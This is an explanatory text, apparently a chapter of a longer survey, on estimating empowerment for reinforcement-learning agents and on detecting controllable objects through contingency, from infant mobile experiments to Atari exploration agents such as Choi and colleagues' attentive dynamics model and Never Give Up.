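Guessing five actions is harder than guessing one. In an open room, the 3,125 sequences of five actions lead to only 61 cells, an average of about 51 sequences per cell. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder predicts the actions one at a time, and in their formula each prediction depends on the two states and the previous action. This keeps the network small but loses some information. Suppose the agent ends one cell up and one cell to the right after three steps. It moved up once, moved right once and stayed put once, in one of six orders. The last action depends on both earlier ones, so a decoder given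 only the previous action must divide its probability between two possibilities, which loses 1 bit. The source can avoid this loss by always using the same order. Doing so doesn't reduce empowerment in a deterministic world, where capacity depends only on the number of end states the agent can reach.

### Training the estimate

The agent records start images, action sequences and end images, and training then repeats four steps:

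1. A convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, turns each image into 100 numbers. These numbers serve as the state.
2. The decoder learns to give a higher probability to the actions the agent actually took.
3. The source shifts towards sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results.
4. A further network updates its estimate of the empowerment of the starting state.

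For a fixed decoder, the best source has a simple form:

ω(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Z(s).

Here u(s, a) is the average of ln q(a | s′, s) over the end states that sequence a can produce, and Z(s) is the sum over all sequences that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β comes from a limit on the source's entropy, which Mohamed and Rezende added because the entropy can otherwise grow without end when actions are continuous. At β = 1, the training objective is the bound, while a larger β gives the source's entropy less weight. With the best source, the objective equals ln Z(s)/β, so the sum that normalises the source also gives the empowerment estimate.

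For example, two presses of the reliable token's keys give 16 possible sequences. Four return the token to its starting square, two lead to each of the four diagonal squares, and one leads to each of the four squares two steps away in a straight line. If n sequences lead to a square, an exact decoder gives each of them a probability of 1/n. With β = 1, those n sequences together add 1 to Z, so Z is 9, the number of reachable squares, and its base-2 logarithm, 3.17 bits, is the exact empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende show more generally that the method reduces to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm when the decoder is exact.

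Computing Z exactly would require summing over every action sequence, which the method is meant to avoid. Instead, one network, h(a | s), approximates the best source, and another, ψ(s), approximates ln Z(s). Training reduces the squared difference between β ln q(a | s′, s) and ln h(a | s) + ψ(s) on the recorded sequences. The empowerment estimate is ψ(s)/β, which takes a single pass through a network. The computation per sequence grows linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially. However, ψ is fitted and can err in either direction, so the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on empowerment.

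Like the block-world agents, the agent compares the available actions and takes the one that leads to the highest estimated empowerment. It uses the source only to measure empowerment, not to draw sequences to act on. Estimating empowerment doesn't require a model of the environment, but to compare actions the agent needs some way of knowing where each one leads. Mohamed and Rezende mention other options, such as using the estimate as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, but choose this rule because it is the simplest.

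### Rooms, boxes, lava and a predator

All the experiments used a horizon of five steps and no task reward. Mohamed and Rezende began with rooms of at most 400 states, where they could also compute empowerment exactly. The learned empowerment maps, made from 20-by-20 images, peaked in the same places as the exact ones: the middle of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors of a two-room world.

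In the two-room world, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, but R² was 0.90. If R² measures how close the estimates are to the exact values, then the estimates rise and fall with the exact values but are somewhat off in level or scale. Such estimates are good enough for an agent that only compares neighbouring states, but not for measuring empowerment in bits.

The box experiments were then repeated from images, without giving the program the boxes' coordinates. In an empty room, empowerment was nearly uniform except close to the walls. It was low around a fixed box and high near a movable one. With a row of four movable boxes, it was highest around the boxes.

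Another world had two rooms, a locked door and a key. Estimated empowerment was highest around the key before the agent picked it up, and highest near the door afterwards. This makes sense because holding the key makes a difference only near the door. It also shows that the estimate can respond to a change in what the agent can do, even when the layout of the rooms stays the same.

In a maze, lava spread from a source at the bottom and eventually filled every corridor the agent hadn't sealed. The agent had nine actions, including laying bricks, and was reset if it touched the lava. It walled off the entrance to a corridor and survived. An agent in a single corridor also protected itself with bricks. These results resemble those of the earlier block-world experiments, except that the empowerment values came from a network trained on images.

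The last test was a physics simulation in which a predator chased the agent and a capture moved the agent to a random place. The agent's actions don't affect where a capture sends it, so being caught lowers empowerment. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape. However, the program received the positions, velocities and angular momentum of both bodies instead of images.

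Only the static rooms had exact values to compare with the estimates. For the boxes, the key and the lava, the evidence is that the maps and the behaviour look right. That is reasonable evidence when scenes are simple enough that it is fairly clear what should happen, but it wouldn't reveal moderate errors.

### Does using images remove the choice of state?

Mohamed and Rezende say that their agent "will reason about all objects that appear within its visual observations", so nobody has to design a state by hand. Their experiments give this some support, since the same kind of image network handled boxes, keys and lava without anyone having to list them. The position of a pushed box also helps the decoder distinguish two action sequences that leave the agent in the same cell, so training favors tracking the box.

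However, the agent can count only what the 100 numbers retain. The image network and the decoder together form one larger decoder from images to actions, so the bound still holds when the image network discards something. The lost detail does lower the estimate, though. If a small object rarely moves, tracking it may barely improve the guesses, and the network could drop it. This would have the same effect as leaving the box out of the sensor in 2005, but no designer would have chosen to do it, and the omission would be harder to notice.

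These experiments hardly test that possibility, because the scenes contained little besides the agent, the walls and a few objects that mattered. Even the lava, which moved by itself, affected the agent's future. The scenes had no equivalent of the randomly blinking lamp, and no small controllable object that the network might fail to represent because of larger ones.

An image can also contain too much information. A strip showing the last five actions would make empowerment the same across the map, as the key display did. Someone would have to crop the strip out, which is a choice of state representation. A single image also doesn't show speed, so someone has to decide how many frames the agent sees.

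The claim is therefore too strong. Images removed the need to list objects in these small worlds, but the designers still decided what the images showed. The output was still a map of good places to be, and it didn't show which objects caused its peaks, just as the map of the taxi world didn't.

### Later estimators

Fixed action sequences also limit the 2015 method. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a noisy grid world where neighbouring cells allow different actions and a wrong move leads to a trap. An agent that observes its position can move safely, but one that commits to a sequence soon loses track of where it is and falls in. With fixed sequences, the exact empowerment of the open area is low and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent that maximises it prefers to stay in a narrow corridor.

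Karl and colleagues kept the variational bound but trained it differently. They argued that the 2015 method needs its entropy limit and squared-error step because improving the source directly only makes it more random. Their method uses a model of the environment, learned from data if necessary, to calculate how a small change in an action changes the next state, so training can improve the source and the decoder together. They also measured empowerment over one step and trained a policy to maximise its sum over many steps, so the agent no longer has to compute empowerment while acting.

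The policy swung a pendulum up and balanced it, kept a ball near the middle of a box, and kept a two-legged robot from falling. In another test, four balls shared a box, and each sensed its surroundings with 40 laser distance readings. The balls avoided the walls and collisions but moved closer to one another than under random control. Karl and colleagues explain that a ball's movements change its readings more when another ball is nearby. The behaviour therefore depended partly on the choice of sensor here too.

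Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, replaced the decoder with a network T that scores pairs of actions and next states. It uses another lower bound, named after Donsker and Varadhan:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log(average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs).

Training raises the scores of real pairs of actions and next states relative to pairs in which the two are independent. A learned forward model supplies the next states for the independent pairs. Kumar measured the effect of one action at a time and used the policy's own actions instead of actions from a separate source, so the result is effective empowerment. The image network had fixed random weights and produced 64 numbers, which Kumar acknowledged might be too few for Atari games.

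With this reward, an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* consistently left the first room and collected rewards, whereas the same learner without it scored nothing. This result is encouraging, but it is one comparison in one game, and another intrinsic reward might have done as well. The bound can also be unstable, because a few large scores can dominate the average of exp(T). *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimates from a version adapted to recorded data as "virtually unbounded".

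A different approach gives up lower bounds and looks for a representation in which capacity is easy to compute. Continuous actions make this harder, because a real number can carry unlimited digits. As Salge and colleagues explain, a noiseless channel that copies such a number has infinite capacity, so the designer has to assume some noise and limit the strength of the actions. If the end state is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, the capacity is

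E(s) = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P.

Each i is a separate direction in which the actions can move the state. The gain gᵢ measures how strongly the actions move the state in that direction relative to the noise, pᵢ is the power allocated to it, and P is the total power. The solution, called water-filling, gives the most power to the strongest directions and none to those that are too weak. With gains of 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, it gives 0.875 to the strong direction and 0.125 to the weak one, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. With a total power of 0.5, it gives all of it to the strong direction.

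Real systems are rarely linear, so Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to find a representation in which they are linear, in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. Their method, Latent-GCE, encodes images and whole action sequences as short lists of numbers. For each starting state, it learns a matrix that predicts the encoded end state from an encoded action sequence, and water-filling on that matrix gives the empowerment. The method built on an earlier version, which Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) had also tested on images of a pendulum in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*.

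Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues. All three kept a ball near the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum upright. They then gave the program 64-by-64 images of the pendulum, two frames at a time so that it could tell how fast the pendulum was moving. Latent-GCE learned an empowerment map close to the analytical solution, and its policy swung the pendulum up and balanced it. Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method failed to give the upright position a high value. The comparison comes from the developers of Latent-GCE, but it shows that agreement in small rooms did not guarantee success on a simple moving system.

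Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but that depends on the learned representation behaving like a linear channel with Gaussian noise. Their networks must also reconstruct the whole image, which favours whatever takes up many pixels, including things the agent can't affect. The 2015 method instead favours whatever helps to identify the actions. Either method could handle a small controllable object poorly, and a pendulum on a plain background doesn't test for that. Water-filling is still in use. According to *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), the standard version varies only the spread of the actions around an average of zero, while the paper's new method also lets the average action affect the capacity.

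## Finding the player's character in Atari games

Psychologists studied contingency in babies long before anyone looked for it in video games. Watson (1966), in *The Development and Generalization of "Contingency Awareness" in Early Infancy*, imagined a living thing that can receive rewards but can't produce them. It could survive if others looked after it, but it would never learn to behave in ways that bring rewards. Watson thought young babies were in a similar position. Watson later told Markson (2004), in *SRCD Oral History Interview*, that the idea was that babies can work out what they control before they can move well enough to control much. "Contingency awareness" was Watson's name for being ready to respond when one's own behaviour has an effect.

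### Babies and mobiles

In 1972, Watson and Ramey reported an experiment in which two-month-old babies had a mobile above them at home for 10 minutes a day over 14 days. According to Cushing's *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers* (1987), one group could make the mobile turn, a second saw it turn regardless of what they did, and a third had a mobile that never moved.

The babies in control turned the mobile by moving their heads. That year, Watson also found that babies with control moved their heads more and smiled and cooed at the toy, while babies without control did neither, as summarized in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021). Watson and Ramey's reports of smiling came from interviews with the mothers, two of whom said their baby's first broad smiles were at the mobile.

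Watson and Ramey then brought the babies into a laboratory, where every baby could control a mobile. Those who had controlled one at home learned to control this one, as did those who had seen only a still mobile. The babies whose mobile had turned regardless of what they did failed to learn, and failed again six weeks later. Two weeks with a mobile they couldn't control seemed to have made it harder for them to notice when they could control one. Later experiments found this interference in some conditions but not in others.

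Other researchers tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to the mobile. In Cushing's account, babies of two and three months doubled their rate of kicking within three minutes, while babies whose mobile moved regardless of their kicks didn't kick more. In a later version, the experimenters moved the ribbon to the less active leg, and all 13 babies switched to kicking with that leg. This is good evidence that babies can detect what they control, although Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues note in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (2021) that the method seems less reliable in laboratories than in homes.

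Watson also proposed that control makes an event more rewarding, but the evidence for this is weaker. A mobile that a baby controls moves at irregular intervals, and irregular movement holds babies' attention even when they have no control over it. Cushing therefore let children aged 12 to 51 months choose between two panels that showed slides of cartoon characters. One panel showed slides when the child pressed it, and the other showed them whether or not the child pressed. The children showed no preference, though Cushing acknowledges that they may not have noticed the difference.

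In an experiment closer to a video game, Bahrick and Watson showed five-month-olds live video of their own legs beside video that didn't follow their movements (*Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, 1985). The babies could tell the two apart, but they looked longer at the video they did not control. Watson proposed that babies lose interest in perfect control at about three months and turn to things that respond often but not always, such as people.

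Watson also suggested that babies might detect control by estimating how often an event follows an action within some span of time, and how often the action came before the event. The first estimate goes from action to event, like a forward model, and the second goes from event to action, like an inverse model. Watson acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that babies make these estimates.

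### Which pixels depend on the next action

Bellemare and colleagues studied how to detect control, leaving aside whether control is rewarding. They wanted a program to learn many Atari games without someone describing the objects in each one. Earlier programs for *Pitfall* and *Frogger* had used hand-written logic or recordings of human play to identify what mattered on the screen.

An Atari image has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours. The player has 18 actions, which are the nine positions of the joystick with or without the fire button. For a game without randomness, Bellemare and colleagues define the contingent region after a history h (everything the agent has seen and done so far) as

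C(h) = the set of pixels (x, y) for which oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵇ(x, y) for some pair of actions a and b.

Here oᵃ(x, y) is the colour the pixel would have in the next image if the agent took action a. A pixel is included if at least two actions would give it different colours.

On the example screen with the token, the lamp and the clock, the region around the reliable token is the four neighbouring squares. It doesn't include the token's own square, which will be empty whichever key the agent presses. Adding a fifth key for staying put would include that square. The region therefore covers the places where the character could be next, and in most games it surrounds the character. It can also have separate parts, because the fire button may put a missile somewhere else on the screen. If the missile then keeps flying straight whatever the player does, it is no longer part of the region, even though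 the player fired it.

This definition doesn't work when a game has randomness. The lamp might happen to come on after "up" and go off after "down", and a comparison of the two images would mark it as contingent. Bellemare and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares the probabilities of the pixel's possible colours under each action:

C(h) = the set of pixels (x, y) for which Tᵃ(x, y) ≠ Tᵇ(x, y) for some pair of actions a and b,

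where Tᵃ(x, y) is the probability distribution over the pixel's next colour if the agent takes action a. The lamp has a one-in-two chance of being on under every key, so it isn't contingent. The squares next to the unreliable token are, because each is more likely to contain the token after one key than after another. Atari games themselves are deterministic, but a single image leaves out much of the console's internal state, so an agent that sees only images may as well treat them as random.

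### Trying the other actions

The simplest way to find the region is to try every action from the same point in the game and compare the images that follow. Bellemare and colleagues could do this because an emulator, a program that imitates the console, can save a situation and return to it. They called this the offline method.

A player can't normally rewind the game, so the researchers used these comparisons to train a predictor. For any location on the screen, it uses the colours in the surrounding 21-by-21 square of pixels, in the current and previous images, to estimate the probability that the location is in the contingent region. The predictor is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. In effect, it learns what the area around the character looks like in each game.

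To save time, they divided the screen into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels and made one prediction per block, which reduced the number of predictions from 33,600 to 1,344. A block counted as contingent if any of its pixels was contingent.

Their online method doesn't need to rewind. It first learns a model of how likely each pixel is to change under each action, and then measures how far apart those predictions are for different actions. Since neither prediction has priority, they added the Kullback–Leibler divergence in one direction to the divergence in the other:

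D(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p).

A pixel counts as contingent if D reaches a threshold δ for at least one pair of actions. These labels are then used to train the same kind of predictor as in the offline method.

The model predicts only whether a pixel will change, since learning all 128 colours would have taken far too much data. If a pixel changes with probability p under one action and q under another, the divergence simplifies to

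D = (p − q) × ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

With perfect predictions in a deterministic game, D would be either zero or infinite, and any threshold would do. Learned predictions fall in between, so the threshold matters a great deal. Bellemare and colleagues found that *Space Invaders* worked best with 0.1 and that *Beam Rider* needed 10, and they settled on 4 for all games. The table shows how different the predictions must be to reach each threshold when the two probabilities add up to 100%:

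| Threshold | Chance of change under one action | Chance of change under another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 42% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

A threshold of 0.1 could easily pick up errors in the model, while a threshold of 10 excludes almost anything uncertain. The unreliable token has a divergence of about 3.13, because the square above it changes with probability 13/16 after "up" and 1/16 after any other key. The threshold of 4 would therefore miss a token that follows the keys most of the time.

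A model that predicts only whether a pixel will change also misses some effects of actions. If a pixel is certain to turn red under one action and blue under another, it changes either way, so the model's prediction for that pixel is the same for both actions.

Both methods needed a recording of a person playing each game for at least two minutes. The program replayed part of the recording and then took 300 random actions, so that its data included situations that random play alone might never reach. The person didn't have to play well or label anything. But a new game would need the same human help, and because of that help the detector didn't have to explore for itself.

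### How well the detectors worked

Bellemare and colleagues tested the detectors on 51 games. Precision is the share of pixels marked as contingent that are actually contingent, and recall is the share of contingent pixels that the detector marks.

| | Offline: mean (range) | Online: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.969 (0.800 to 1.000) | 0.919 (0.365 to 0.998) |
| Precision | 0.396 (0.016 to 0.769) | 0.217 (0.000 to 0.836) |
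| Recall | 0.573 (0.000 to 0.985) | 0.356 (0.000 to 0.985) |

The accuracy figures aren't very informative, because most of the screen is usually not contingent. If 3% of the pixels are contingent, a detector that never marks anything is 97% accurate. Even with the offline method, about 60% of the marked pixels were not contingent on average, and the detector missed more than 40% of the contingent ones.

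Bellemare and colleagues attribute the low precision and recall to the blocks, which blur the edges of the region. This explains the low precision, since a single contingent pixel adds 24 neighbours to the region, but not the low recall, because enlarging a region can't remove any of its pixels. A perfect block predictor would have a recall of 1, so most of the missed pixels must be due to the predictor's errors.

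This mattered less for tracking, for which a blurred patch in the right place is enough. They report that the offline predictor correctly identified the region around the player's character in every game that had one.

### From a region to a position

A Bayes filter turned the patches into a single position. It relies on two assumptions: that the player controls one character, whose position produces the contingencies, and that this character moves smoothly. It keeps a probability for every possible position and works as follows:

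1. At the start of a game, give every position the same probability.
2. At each step, spread the probability of each position over nearby positions, since the character may have moved.
3. Raise the probability of positions close to where the predictor finds contingency, and lower the others.
4. Take the most probable position as the character's location, and return to step 2 for the next image.

Suppose the predictor gives a score of 0.6 to a patch near the character's last position and 0.8 to a patch on the far side of the screen. If the last position makes the nearby patch thirty times as likely as the distant one, the filter will choose the nearby patch despite its lower score. This is how the filter can tolerate so many false detections, as long as they don't stay in one place for long.

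The program then used the character's position to improve its features, the facts about the screen from which it learned. The Basic feature set used 28,672 yes-or-no features to record which colours appeared in each tile of a 16 by 14 grid. The learner gave each feature a weight and added up the weights of those present to estimate future reward. It could learn that a red object in a certain tile was bad on average, but not that it was bad only when the character was next to it.

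To fix this, Bellemare and colleagues divided the character's possible positions into a 10-by-10 grid and gave every Basic feature a separate weight for each cell. The extended set had 2,867,200 features. They also extended MaxCol, a set that recorded the two most common colours in each tile of a 32-by-30 grid, to more than 12 million features.

None of this changed how the agent explored. Its only reward was the change in the game's score, and it took a random action 5% of the time with or without the extra features. The learner used contingency to locate its character, but contingency added no reward for going somewhere new or controlling anything.

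### The effect on play

They designed the method on five games and then ran it with fixed settings on the other 46. Each feature set had 30 separate runs per game, with 10,000 episodes in each run. The table compares average scores over the last 500 episodes and counts a difference only when the 99% confidence intervals don't overlap:

| Original features | Better with the character's position | Worse | No clear difference |
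|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17 games | 7 games | 22 games |
| MaxCol | 22 games | 6 games | 18 games |

Those results use the offline detector. With the online detector, adding the character's position to MaxCol still improved performance, though by less, and adding it to Basic made no significant difference. Bellemare and colleagues think this is because the single threshold made the detector inaccurate in many games and the character hard to track.

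This is a solid result for 2012, since the tests covered many games that played no part in the method's design. But the extended sets also had a hundred times as many features, and the experiments didn't pair the original features with the position of anything other than the supposed character. They therefore show that an estimated position helped, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing the object the agent controls.

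### Where the tracking failed

In *Asterix*, the agent's actions affect the icons that show how many lives remain, so the icons belong in the contingent region by definition, as the key display does on the example screen. But they interfered with the filter, which could track the character only roughly while the agent had more than one life left. A more accurate detector wouldn't have helped, because it would still have included the icons. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the lower score of the extended MaxCol features in this game to this tracking problem, although the extended Basic features still outscored the original ones.

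In side-scrolling and first-person games, much of the screen moves when the player moves, so the contingent region can cover most of the image and its centre is a poor guide to where the character is. This applied to 15 of the 51 games. Adding the extended features to Basic rarely helped in these games, but it made performance significantly worse in only one.

In some games, the agent controls several important regions at once. The filter keeps only one position, even if the detector found every region. Bellemare and colleagues assumed there was one character to find, so their method could locate that character but not discover how many things the agent controlled. It could tell a character from an icon only by how each moved.

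Atari researchers soon moved away from hand-designed features. A program called Deep Q-Networks used a neural network to learn its own features from the images, and Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, describe its results as dramatically better than those of earlier approaches. Contingency remained useful for exploration. Six games had been too hard for all of the 2012 feature sets, and Bellemare and colleagues suggested that such games might need smarter exploration. Choi and colleagues later used contingency for this purpose.

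## Exploring Atari games by counting where the controlled object has been

The 2012 detectors needed recordings of human play and did not change how the agent explored. In a paper released in 2018 and published in 2019, Choi and colleagues described an agent that learns to find its character while it plays and earns a bonus for taking the character somewhere new.

### Finding the character by guessing the last action

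Their detector, which they call an attentive dynamics model, is an inverse model that works from two consecutive images. A convolutional network first reduces each image to a 9-by-9 grid of cells, each with its own list of features. Two small networks then process every cell separately:

1. One gives the cell a score for each possible action, e(i, j), based on the cell's current features and how they have changed since the previous image.
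2. The other gives the cell an attention weight, α(i, j), based on its current features alone. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1 over the 81 cells.

The prediction combines the scores according to the weights:

p(action | both images) = softmax(Σ α(i, j) e(i, j)).

The softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the action the agent took.

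The attention should settle on what the agent controls because only those cells help predict the action. In *Freeway*, the player moves a chicken across a road full of cars, and the cars move the same way whatever the player does. Suppose the game has three actions, and the chicken's cell gives a score of 4 to the correct one and 0 to the others, while a car's cell gives 0 to all three. With all the weight on the chicken, the correct action gets a probability of 96%. With half the weight on the car, it gets 79%, and with all of it on the car, 33%. Training therefore moves weight from the cars to the chicken without needing labels for either.

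The attention focuses on whatever part of the screen best reveals the agent's action. On the example screen, that would be the key display rather than the unreliable token. The method finds the character only if the character is the clearest evidence of the agent's action.

Sometimes the model has no evidence of which cell contains the controlled object. While the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* is mid-jump, the controls have no effect, so no cell reveals the action. Early in *Freeway*, the agent presses "up" almost every time, so the model can guess the action correctly wherever its attention is. Choi and colleagues therefore added a small penalty for concentrated attention, which spreads the weights when prediction is impossible, and also trained the model to predict the action from each cell alone. These additions clearly helped on *Freeway* and made little difference on *Montezuma's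 Revenge*.

They also smoothed the attention over time:

ᾱₜ = (1 − ωₜ) ᾱₜ₋₁ + ωₜ αₜ,

where ωₜ is the largest single weight in the current image. If one cell has nearly all the weight, the new estimate replaces the old one. If the weight is spread evenly, ωₜ is only 1/81 and the old estimate hardly changes, so the program can remember where the character was during a jump. The cell with the largest smoothed weight becomes the character's location, (x, y).

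Choi and colleagues compared these locations with the true ones in the game's memory. The error was typically one or two cells, which is fairly coarse, since two cells are more than a fifth of the screen's width. The error rose when the agent entered a new room, then fell as the model learned what the room looked like.

### A bonus for new places

The program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and pays a bonus that shrinks with the count:

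r⁺ = 1 / √n(x, y, c, R).

n is the number of visits so far in training, c is a label for the room, and R is the score since the start of the episode. The bonus is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The agent learns from a weighted sum of this bonus and the game's reward.

The room label is necessary because the same position on the screen can occur in many rooms. To produce the label, a fixed random network reduces each image to 64 numbers. If these numbers are close to the average of an existing cluster, the image joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one.

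The score roughly indicates what the character has done. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it rises from 0 to 100 when the character picks up the key. Including the score in the counts makes familiar places count as new once the character has the key, which gives the agent a reason to go back across the room to the door.

The bonus rewards the agent for moving the controlled object to new places, not for having control. An agent that moves its character back and forth in the open keeps the same amount of control, but its bonus shrinks with every visit. A character that can move in four directions earns no more than one that can move in two. Contingency only determines which object's position the program counts. Pushing a block or opening a door adds nothing to the bonus until the character gets somewhere new, the score changes, or the room looks different enough to start a new cluster.

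### What the location contributed

Choi and colleagues first added the bonus to A2C, a standard learner that trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average score rose from 13 to 6,635. They also tested versions that counted fewer things, and a version that took the true location and the true room number from the game's memory. The table shows the best average scores over 100 million steps, each averaged over three runs:

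| What the program counted | *Freeway* | *Frostbite* | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Private Eye* | *Seaquest* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2C) | 7 | 1,099 | 13 | 574 | 2,401 | 0 |
| Room | 11 | 1,313 | 15 | 2,692 | 1,810 | 94 |
| Room and score | 34 | 941 | 9 | 5,458 | 2,056 | 77 |
| Location and room | 34 | 5,066 | 6,558 | 5,377 | 1,978 | 1,374 |
| Location, room and score | 34 | 4,260 | 6,635 | 5,316 | 5,169 | 204 |
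| True location and room, with score | 34 | 4,418 | 6,600 | 24,296 | 6,113 | 1,100 |

Nearly all of the gain on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from the controlled object's location, and the accumulated score added little. The agent did no better with the true location than with the learned one. When Choi and colleagues replaced the location with random coordinates, the agent did about as well as with no location, so the gain didn't come just from having more situations to count.

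In *Private Eye*, however, counting rooms and scores alone reached 5,458, and adding the learned location didn't help. With the true locations and room numbers, the score rose to 24,296. Better room labels could explain much of the rise, because many rooms in the game look alike and were hard to cluster. The rise therefore may not mean that the detector tracked the character badly.

In *Venture*, the room clusters worked about as well as the true room numbers, so the rise from 204 to 1,100 seems to come from using the character's true location instead of the learned one. The character is also tiny, which may make it hard to locate. However, when the count left out the game score, the agent reached 1,374 with the learned location, more than it did with the true one. Either counting the score hurt the agent in this game or three runs are too few to tell.

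None of the experiments used the location without room labels, so they don't show how much the labels contributed to the result on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The labels probably mattered a lot, because without them, visiting a cell in one room would use up the bonus for the same cell in every other room. The results suggest that counting the controlled object's positions helped a lot in some games and made little or no difference in others.

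A stronger learner, PPO, raised the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* to 11,618 after 500 million steps. PPO without the bonus scored 29. In both cases, the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time so that the agent couldn't memorize a sequence. On *Private Eye*, the bonus raised the score from 942 to 11,000. On *Venture*, it made almost no difference: PPO scored 1,916 with the bonus and 1,875 without it.

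These scores were excellent at the time, and locating the character was a good way to measure novelty. But an agent could reach similar scores without locating anything. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as a novelty bonus. In a later comparison in *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), random network distillation scored about 10,100 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, 8,700 on *Private Eye* and 1,900 on *Venture*.

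### Later agents

Badia and colleagues also used an inverse model, but they didn't reduce its output to a single location. Their agent, Never Give Up, turns each image into a list of features, f(x), which an inverse model has learned for predicting actions. It stores the features of every image in the current episode and computes a bonus from the most similar ones:

r = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(x), fᵢ)) + 0.001).

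K is close to 1 for nearly identical features and falls towards 0 as they differ more, so the sum approximates a visit count. The memory starts empty in each episode, which encourages the agent to return to familiar places that may lead somewhere new. A second factor, based on random network distillation, multiplies the bonus by up to five for images that are new over all of training.

A test in a maze shows what the inverse model adds. Every piece of wall changed colour at random at each step, so the agent almost never saw the same image twice. With features learned by the inverse model, the agent explored each branch as far as it could before backtracking. With random features, it learned to avoid hitting the walls, which would end the episode. But it could still earn a large bonus by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made every image look new.

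Never Give Up scored about 100,000 on *Private Eye*, nine times as much as Choi and colleagues' agent. It also scored 8,400 on *Pitfall!*, where earlier agents without special help had never earned a positive score. But on *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 10,400, slightly below the 11,618 of Choi and colleagues' agent, despite training on 35 billion frames rather than 2 billion. The same base learner with random network distillation alone also scored 10,400, so the inverse-model features gave no visible advantage in that game.

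Other agents have overtaken the score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, though *Agent57* (2020) reports 9,352, which is still below it. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 12,437 after 1 billion frames. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version of Go-Explore, a program that returns to places it remembers before exploring from them. This version beat the human record of 1.2 million points, and its developers had to repair the game software because the score counter overflowed at 1 million.

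A high score in this game doesn't always mean good exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in one room that lets the character exchange a key for points without opening a door. Since the key in the first room reappears after a while, an agent can repeat this forever. Including the accumulated score in the visit counts would make the problem worse, because every exchange would make the whole level count as new again.

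In *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) also counted visits in a space of learned features, but with a longer memory. Their program, RECODE, groups similar features into clusters and keeps a count for each cluster over thousands of episodes. It was the first agent to reach the end screen of *Pitfall!*.

Long training is still a practical obstacle for such agents. When *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) re-implemented Never Give Up, the agent earned no reward on *Montezuma's Revenge* in 50 million steps. That is a tiny fraction of the original training, so the result is better evidence of how much training the method needs than of its final performance.

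### What an inverse model keeps and misses

Never Give Up uses features of a kind that Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They trained the features to predict the action taken between two consecutive images, and rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the features' next values. They hoped the features would leave out whatever the agent can't affect, since that doesn't help identify the action.

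Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, tested this idea on simple images of moving dots. They trained the features with two losses, one for predicting the action and one for predicting the next features. When one dot was controlled and another moved at random, the features varied in only two significant directions, the two coordinates of the controlled dot. With two independently controlled dots, there were four directions. This is clear evidence that action prediction can filter out a distraction. But two dots that moved together under a single control also gave only two directions. The number of directions therefore reflects how many independent things the agent can do, which may differ from the number of objects.

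One-step prediction can miss late effects, such as the distant switch's effect on the lamp. Badia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest learning controllable features "beyond a simple inverse dynamics model".

Features learned by predicting actions may not fully capture even an action's immediate effect if another effect already reveals the action. In one of Ivashkov and colleagues' tasks, an agent pushed a block around a table. A linear readout of the features recovered 99% of the variation in the agent's position but only 66% of the variation in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for a method that didn't predict actions. This is probably because the agent's own movement already reveals the action, so predicting it doesn't require tracking the block closely. In a robot task with a cube, however, the features captured the cube's position almost perfectly.

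A different problem arises when actions have no effect. The images then contain no evidence of the action, so the model can only learn which actions the agent tends to choose. If the agent chooses actions based on an on-screen clock, keeping the clock in the features improves the prediction even though the agent can't affect the clock. Random actions prevent this, but an agent that is learning to play chooses its actions based on what it sees.

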